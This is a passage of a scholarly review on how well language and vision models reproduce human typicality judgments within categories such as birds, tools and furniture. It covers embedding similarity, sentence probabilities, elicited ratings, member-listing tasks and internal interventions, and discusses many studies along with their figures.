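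In the revised study, using deeper layers mostly did not improve the match with human ratings, even though these layers take surrounding words into account. BERT's correlation with the 1973 ratings fell from .38 to −.12. This is fair evidence against the simple objection that Shani and colleagues had examined the wrong part of the models. It is not conclusive, because they chose each layer for how well its groups matched human categories. A layer that separates birds sharply from furniture may do so by making all birds nearly alike, which would erase the differences that typicality depends on. The layer that best matches human categories can also change during training. In the model OLMo-7B, it shifted from layer 28 towards the middle of the network.

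Other ways of extracting concepts from a language model have worked better. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived concept representations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and compared them with fixed word embeddings. The Llama representations agreed better with people's ratings of how similar pairs of concepts are. They also predicted ratings of items on particular features well, across 52 category-feature pairs. These are not typicality ratings, but the result shows that models of the size Shani and colleagues tested can contain much human-like structure that their input embeddings do not reveal.

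### Choosing a distance

Cosine similarity gives every dimension of an embedding equal weight. Typicality, as Hampton describes it, is similarity in only the respects that matter to the concept. There is no reason to expect equal weights to pick out those respects.

Suppose "bird" has the embedding (1, 1), "robin" (3, 1) and "penguin" (1, 2). The cosine similarity to "bird" is .89 for robin and .95 for penguin, so penguin seems more typical. If the first coordinate of each embedding is multiplied by three, the similarities become .98 and .96, and robin seems more typical. This rescaling adds no information to the model. A low correlation between cosine similarities and human typicality ratings may therefore mean that the model lacks the relevant distinctions, or only that weighting all dimensions equally obscures them.

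Research on similarity judgments suggests that weighting matters in practice. Peterson et al. (2018) found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted people's similarity judgments well but missed some of their structure, and that a simple transformation of the embeddings corrected this. A transformation fitted to human data could succeed merely by copying those data. *Human alignment of neural network representations* tests this by learning a linear transformation from one set of human judgments and applying it to two others, where it also substantially improved agreement. A network's size and design had almost no effect on agreement, while its training data and task mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well but not royal or sports-related objects, so an average over all of Rosch's categories would combine categories with good and poor agreement.

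*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) defines typicality by an item's position along an axis that a network learns for separating one kind of thing from another, such as animals from plants, rather than by its distance from a name or an average. Items that have the distinguishing features of their kind more strongly lie further along the axis, and the simplified networks that the theory covers also perform better on them. The most typical item is therefore an extreme one, as with the tall trees that experts preferred, whereas on the usual definition it is the most central one. Two researchers using these different definitions could rank the same embeddings differently without either having made a mistake.

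### Rankings within 27 categories

Several of these problems disappear if researchers calculate a separate correlation for each category. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) does this for 27 categories, including birds, kitchen utensils and weather. Its results were comparable whether the category name or the average of the items served as the centre, which makes the same ambiguity in Shani and colleagues' paper less worrying.

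The best language model, MiniLM, had an average correlation of .43. GloVe, which like word2vec gives each word one fixed embedding, had .42. Word2vec had only .22 here, although it was among the best models in Shani and colleagues' study, so the ranking of models depends heavily on the test.

Vemuri and colleagues used newer human data, in which 250 people had 30 seconds per category to list members. They counted an item as more typical if more people named it. This measures production frequency rather than how good an example people judge the item to be, and in San Diego the two had an average rank correlation of only .546. If the same holds for the newer lists, a model that reproduced people's typicality ratings perfectly would score about .55 on this test, which makes MiniLM's .43 look considerably better than it would against a maximum of 1.

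Vemuri and colleagues also tested networks trained to label photographs, collecting at least 20 pictures for each item and averaging their embeddings. The best network's correlation with the human ratings averaged only .15. For birds, one network's correlation was .24 with averaged pictures, but it ranged from −.25 to .47 over 100 trials that each used one random picture per bird. The result of an early test of a vision model on a few pictures could therefore have depended heavily on which pictures were used.

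Combining the language and vision models' predictions raised the best average to .50. Vemuri and colleagues acknowledge that this gain is partly automatic, because they fitted the combination to the human data in each category and adding a predictor can never worsen such a fit. CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions together, needed no fitting and scored .41 with words and .27 with pictures. Learning from captions therefore seems to bring a model's treatment of pictures closer to people's lists.

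The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the vision models. People who list birds in 30 seconds are recalling words, and chickens may come up often without looking much like other birds. A better test would use people's judgments of pictures.

### Typicality in pictures

In 2015, Brenden Lake and colleagues reported that people's typicality judgments of pictures correlated with how confidently a neural network classified the pictures. However, a network could classify a picture confidently either because the picture is close to the average of its category or because it is far from every other category.

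*From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) separated these possibilities by combining five vision networks with prototype, exemplar and boundary accounts of categories. On the boundary account, a line separates each category from the others, and the pictures furthest inside the category are the most typical.

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw five pictures from one category and chose the most and the least typical. Inbar and Golan kept only the 785 of the original 1,500 categories in which all five pictures clearly belonged, so non-members could not inflate the agreement between the human data and the models, as they can with Rosch's ratings. The results were much the same when they included the other categories.

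There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five pictures, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The most accurate model was right 15.3% of the time. Predicting one person's choices from other people's gave a ceiling of 32.75%, so the model closed a little over a third of the gap between guessing and that ceiling.

The best-performing combination used a prototype and a network trained to label pictures, but its lead over the alternatives was not consistently reliable. Similarly, with artificial categories, typicality effects could not show whether people relied on prototypes or remembered examples. Here, however, all 15 combinations made distinct predictions in simulations, so a larger set of human judgments could separate them.

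The boundary account was clearly the best at classifying pictures but not at predicting which ones people found typical. This directly supports using typicality as a benchmark, because the method that classifies items most accurately may not rank them by typicality the way people do.

### Better agreement on similarity

Recent studies have often found closer agreement between people and models when comparing similarity judgments across many things than when comparing typicality within one category. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports that embeddings from language models best accounted for people's similarity judgments of natural scenes. Networks trained to assign category labels did worse, possibly because such training reduces each scene to a fixed label that is equally distant from every other label. That could also explain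 why Vemuri and colleagues found such low correlations for vision models, since training a network to tell robins from other birds does not reward it for keeping robins close to the average bird.

Training on labels may not always be harmful. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) argues that training on very broad distinctions can be enough to produce human-like representations. If so, any harm may come from fine-grained labels rather than from labels in general. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) also reports a close match between people and models trained on both pictures and text.

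A model can agree with people's similarity judgments and still correlate weakly with their typicality ratings. If it places birds near other birds and far from furniture, it will agree with people about most pairs of things, even if it arranges the birds at random. Similarity judgments across many kinds of things mostly test these broad distinctions, on which Shani and colleagues also found that models and people agree.

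A high correlation can come from a single broad distinction. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) had people pick the odd one out from sets of words and compared the resulting similarities with those in language models. The agreement was largely due to concreteness, which separates words like "table" from words like "justice". Once the researchers separated concreteness from word frequency, length and spelling, the human similarities were related only to concreteness, while the models' similarities were also related to other properties.

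This objection applies less to typicality ratings within a category such as furniture, because all the items are concrete. It is stronger when researchers pool the 1978 items, which range from sciences to kitchen utensils.

Agreement between human ratings and model representations will be harder to interpret as developers start to train for it. In work published in 2023 and 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used human similarity judgments to adjust the representations of vision models. If a model was trained on such judgments, its agreement with people shows that the training worked, not that people and networks form the same concepts independently. Typicality ratings not used in training would then be a useful check, provided they cover only clear members of each category and researchers rank each category separately.

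## Typicality in the answers and predictions of language models

A language model could place the embedding of "robin" close to that of "bird" without using this closeness when it completes a sentence or answers a question. Besides measuring distances between embeddings, researchers therefore test how models behave, usually by adapting tasks that psychologists gave to people.

| What researchers measure in a model | Human task it resembles |
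|---|---|
| The probability of "bird" after "A robin is a" | Verifying that a robin is a bird |
| The probability of "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax" | Judging whether a fact about robins extends to all birds |
| The number it gives when asked how typical a robin is | Rating typicality |
| The birds it names when asked for examples | Listing the members of a category |

The first pair is the loosest match. Psychologists timed people's answers, whereas language model researchers record the probability that a model assigns to a word. That probability reflects how likely the word is to come next in a text, which differs from how readily someone accepts the sentence as true.

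### Completing "A robin is a"

In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) turned 565 items from Rosch's 1975 ratings into sentences such as "A robin is a bird" and measured the probability that several models, including BERT and GPT-2, gave to the category name.

The measurement leaves out the item itself because the probability of a whole sentence depends partly on how common its words are. Rare words can also inflate the score. The model RoBERTa splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", and gives "ich" a very high probability after "ostr". That would raise the score of the whole sentence for a reason that has nothing to do with birds.

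The rank correlations between the models' probabilities and the human ratings ranged from .24 to .41 and were generally higher for larger models. For comparison, Misra and colleagues used a program that predicts each word from the previous four, using counts of word sequences in Wikipedia. It had the lowest correlation, but several of the smaller neural networks did little better. Some of the agreement therefore requires only a record of which words tend to follow which. The marker search model similarly explained people's response times by how often an item and its category name occur together.

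These correlations pooled all ten categories, which can hide agreement within each one. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated the test within each category and found positive correlations in nearly all of them, though their strength varied widely. In BERT, the correlation with typicality was stronger for categories whose items appeared more often in the training text (a correlation of .70 across the ten categories). This figure rose to .98 without "tool" and "toy", but the increase is less impressive because the researchers excluded those two after seeing that they did not fit.

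Roberts and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty. They made 50 copies of each model, switched off a random selection of units in each copy, and calculated how much the probabilities varied across copies, relative to their average. The probabilities varied more for atypical items in models that fill in missing words, like BERT, but more for typical items in models that predict the next word, like GPT-2.

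Roberts and colleagues speculate that people rarely say anything as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird", so a model trained to predict the next word may be uncertain how to complete such sentences. They could not test this because GPT-2's training text is not public. The copies are damaged versions of one model, and Roberts and colleagues do not claim that these copies vary as a group of people would.

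### Extending a new fact

In their second experiment, Misra and colleagues gave the models a premise such as "Saws can dax" and measured the probability of "All tools can dax". People generalise more readily from typical members of a category, so a model that generalises as people do should give the conclusion a higher probability after a premise about a typical tool. Because "dax" is a nonsense word, the model cannot rely on facts from its training data.

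A model could still score well through shortcuts. It might repeat "can dax" because it has just processed those words, whatever the category. To measure this, Misra and colleagues kept the premise but changed the conclusion to an unrelated category. A model might also respond to individual words in the premise regardless of their order, so they tested the original conclusions again after shuffling the words in each premise. Together, the two measures accounted for 43% of the variation in the original scores, almost all of it due to the repetition measure.

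After the researchers removed these effects, the correlations with Rosch's ratings still ranged from .27 to .45. The program that looks back only four words cannot produce this result, because by the end of the conclusion the premise is more than four words back. The second experiment is therefore better evidence than the first that the models had learned something about categories, although larger models had almost no advantage over smaller ones.

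Misra and colleagues concluded that text alone is not enough to learn human-like typicality. But they tested models from 2018 to 2020, and later models have given ratings closer to people's when researchers simply ask for them.

### Asking for ratings

Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to rate lists of items for typicality. They compared its answers with Dutch norms for 15 categories and English norms for 11. The average correlation was .58 with the Dutch norms, .64 with ratings from younger English speakers and .60 with ratings from older ones. The best embedding measure in their earlier study had reached .37 on the same Dutch norms.

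The table shows how much the results varied by category. The last column gives the correlation between ChatGPT's ratings of the Dutch items (in English translation) in two sessions a few days apart.

| Category | Dutch norms | English norms (younger adults) | ChatGPT with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | .92 | .73 | .95 |
| Fruit | .85 | .61 | .94 |
| Vehicles | .79 | .74 | .92 |
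| Tools | .31 | .57 | .82 |
| Vegetables | .23 | .64 | .91 |
| Birds | .19 | .42 | .69 |

The Dutch norms include each person's ratings, so Heyman and Heyman could treat ChatGPT as a 29th participant. On average, its ratings were slightly further from the group's than a typical person's were. Its ratings were closer than any of the 28 people's for musical instruments, but further away than anyone's for birds. Inconsistency in ChatGPT's answers cannot explain the result for birds, because a rater whose two sets of answers correlate at .69 could still correlate at about .83 (the square root of .69) with the true averages if the rater's answers differed from them only by random variation.

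Gupta and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, for ratings in five languages. They instructed it to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country and averaged ten ratings of each item. The average rank correlation with people's answers was .74 for French, .69 for English, .46 for German, .44 for Spanish and .17 for Portuguese. The Portuguese norms came from children, which may partly explain the low correlation.

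Those human data record how many people named each item. GPT-4o-mini's English ratings matched these counts more closely than people's typicality ratings did in the San Diego study. The model's ratings may therefore be more closely tied than human ratings to how readily people think of an item, although the two studies used different lists.

Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, had GPT-4 rate how typical a text is of a concept, such as a literary genre or a political party. GPT-4 matched human judgments at least as well as the best previous method, which required training a version of BERT on hundreds of thousands of documents. Several other recent models reached moderate agreement at best. Rating a text differs from rating the word "robin" because the text itself supplies many of the features to compare with the concept.

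Newer models still do not match people's judgements on every kind of typicality. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compares which events people and models consider typical, across 28 combinations of model and prompt. It measures agreement using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Only GPT-5.4, when prompted to reason step by step, exceeded .4 for both typical and atypical events (.43 and .51). The test covered only events, so it does not show how well GPT-5.4 would rate the typicality of members of a category, such as birds.

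### Naming members

Language models differ more from people in listing tasks. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers and eight models to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses. For each category, they compared the five answers people produced most readily with the five each model produced most readily. The highest overlap for any model was 24%.

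The models also invented kinds of things by combining words. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, for example, produced Italian phrases for a "red California fir" and a candelabrum with 13 arms. About 18% of its answers did not appear in a large collection of Italian text, the lowest proportion for any of the models.

Pedrotti and colleagues then gave the models an easier test, which was to pick the more available of two kinds. They paired the answer that came most readily to people with the one that came least readily, such as a tumbler and a shot glass. They counted an answer as correct if "A tumbler is a type of glass" was more predictable to the model than the corresponding sentence about a shot glass. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was right 73% of the time for categories where people had given up to five common answers, and 61% of the time where they had given more than ten. Several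 models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

This test scored whole sentences, so a model could succeed because "tumbler" is the more common word. Misra and colleagues had avoided this problem by measuring only the category name. The Italian study also treats the most available kind as the most typical, though the two can differ.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which asked 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of various categories. Each model answered each question up to eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of all answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 18 of the 20 categories that also appear in human norms, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. The models mostly chose things people would recognise as good examples, but they rarely gave people's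 second most common answers, such as "orange" for fruit.

### Repeated questions and differences between models

No published study appears to have put McCloskey and Glucksberg's repeated membership questions to language models. The closest is Heyman and Heyman's repeated rating test, in which ChatGPT's two sets of ratings correlated at .86 for the Dutch items and .84 for the English ones. They point out that in Barsalou's research, people's ratings made a day apart correlated at .87.

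The two figures are similar but measure different things. People's consistency fell from .92 after an hour to .80 after one to four weeks, presumably because they forgot their earlier answers or their ideas changed. Each ChatGPT session was a new chat with the same underlying version, so neither explanation applies to it. Its ratings differed because such programs choose their words partly at random.

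This matters for any attempt to repeat the 1978 experiment. If a model has the same chance of answering "yes" in each new conversation, its answers will change at least as often as they go against the majority. People changed their answers about doubtful items only about half as often as they disagreed about them, because individuals tend to keep their views. Repeated answers from one model therefore cannot substitute for answers from a group of people. Researchers can also set many models to always choose the most probable word, which would remove most of the inconsistency without making the model's concept of furniture any more precise.

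A better test would measure the probability of "yes" directly and vary the wording of the question. It would also need to include easy items such as chair and cucumber, because models can be inconsistent even when the correct answer is clear. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) reports that models' answers about whether something belongs to a listed set can change when the list is reordered. Order does not affect membership, so this inconsistency does not indicate a borderline case. As in 1978, changed answers would be evidence of vagueness only if they were concentrated among the doubtful items.

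Differences between people are better studied, and models generally reproduce too little of them. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) simulated groups of individuals with language models and compared their colour associations and their judgments of how similar concepts are. No model came close to human diversity, and models trained to match human preferences were generally less diverse than other models. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), models gave less varied word associations than a sample of 100 people at every setting of the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

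Individual models have some lasting preferences of their own. Parikh found that Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight attempts when asked for a cheese, while the usual answer was cheddar. But most models gave the same few answers, and in three families of open models this similarity grew most during supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example responses. Models' frequent choice of oaks and hammers may therefore come as much from how developers teach them to answer as from what they learned about trees and tools.

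### Copied norms and word frequency

A model's ratings could match people's because the model reproduces human ratings from its training data. Rosch published her ratings in 1975, and Shani and colleagues have since put them online. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may have been trained on the human norms.

ChatGPT does not seem to have simply copied published average ratings. If it had, its correlations should have been close to 1, and birds, the standard textbook example, should not have been its worst category. But a model may learn from textbooks that robins are typical birds without memorising any ratings, which would also raise its score.

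Unpublished norms are a better safeguard against copying. Pedrotti and colleagues collected their Italian data in 2023 and did not release them before testing the models, so the models could not have been trained on them. The models' low scores cannot show how much copying helped in other studies, because the language, task and models all differed. To measure the effect of copying, researchers would need to collect new ratings for items not in any published norms, then test the same model on these and on published items of similar familiarity.

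New norms do not rule out an effect of word frequency, but the evidence for one is mixed. Roberts and colleagues found no correlation between an item's typicality and how often it appeared in BERT's training text, and only a very weak one (−.08) between its frequency and BERT's probabilities. Item frequency alone is therefore unlikely to have produced their results. How often an item appears alongside its category name may still have contributed, and the four-word program used this kind of information.

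Word frequency also fails to explain which category member models name. Parikh found only 14 of 96 categories in which the models' most popular answer was also the one most common in text. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot" but made up just 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. If the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have had an average share of 12%, rather than the 63% he observed. Within a category, the models did tend to give more common words more often (average correlation of .30), so frequency seems to affect which answers are available without determining the most popular one.

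Even a model that has never seen the norms may only be reporting what people think. Gupta and colleagues' prompt encouraged this by asking the model to answer as a resident of a particular country. Someone can correctly report that Americans consider robins typical birds without treating robins differently in their own reasoning. To test whether a model uses typicality in its reasoning, researchers could ask it to rate how typical various birds are, then check whether it generalises new facts to other birds more readily from those it rated highly.

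### Intervening on the model and inventing categories

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, looked for the internal information that language models use when they extend a property from a category to its members. They asked four models questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. Logically, a property of all birds applies equally to every kind of bird. But Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people were more willing to extend a property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds.

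The models correctly extended the property to members of the category and withheld it from non-members in 79% to 90% of cases. They were also more likely to answer "yes" when the item was similar to the category. The correlations ranged from .59 to .68 with a similarity measure derived from people's odd-one-out judgments.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether membership and similarity were separate inside the models by copying part of a model's internal activity from one question to another. For example, they might copy activity from a question about birds and robins into the model while it processed a question about birds and orchids. If the copied part represents "the second thing is a kind of the first", the answer should change from "no" to "yes". They used 3,000 examples to find the best part to copy, then tested it on others.

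With the odd-one-out measure, the intervention had the expected effect in 80% to 85% of ordinary cases, but in only 63% to 67% of cases where membership and similarity conflicted, as with an unusual bird or a birdlike insect. With a text-based similarity measure, the drop was smaller, about three to five percentage points. The part of the model that carries information about membership therefore seems to carry information about similarity as well. A correlation between embeddings and ratings could not show this, because it does not reveal which information the model uses. Researchers have begun to apply interventions to listing tasks too. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) describes experiments that steer the internal activity of five open models while they name animals.

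The words "robin" and "orchid" still appear often in a model's training text. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing both the things and their properties. They arranged eight things in a branching hierarchy, so that those in the same category shared more properties, and described them in sentences made of nonsense words. They mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

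One extra property appeared with only one member of a category. After training, the models gave this property a higher probability for the category's other member than they gave properties learned from things in other categories. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text. The models must therefore have learned the categories from the shared properties, since no published norms or earlier texts about these things existed. With the same amount of training text, larger models generalised less along category lines, perhaps because they could memorise each fact separately.

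However, the experiment does not test typicality, because every invented thing shares the same number of properties with the others, so none is more central. A further experiment could use an invented category modelled on Rosch and Mervis's letter strings, in which some members share more with the rest than others do. If the text mentioned every member equally often, this experiment could show whether a language model develops typicality effects without human ratings or differences in word frequency to produce them.
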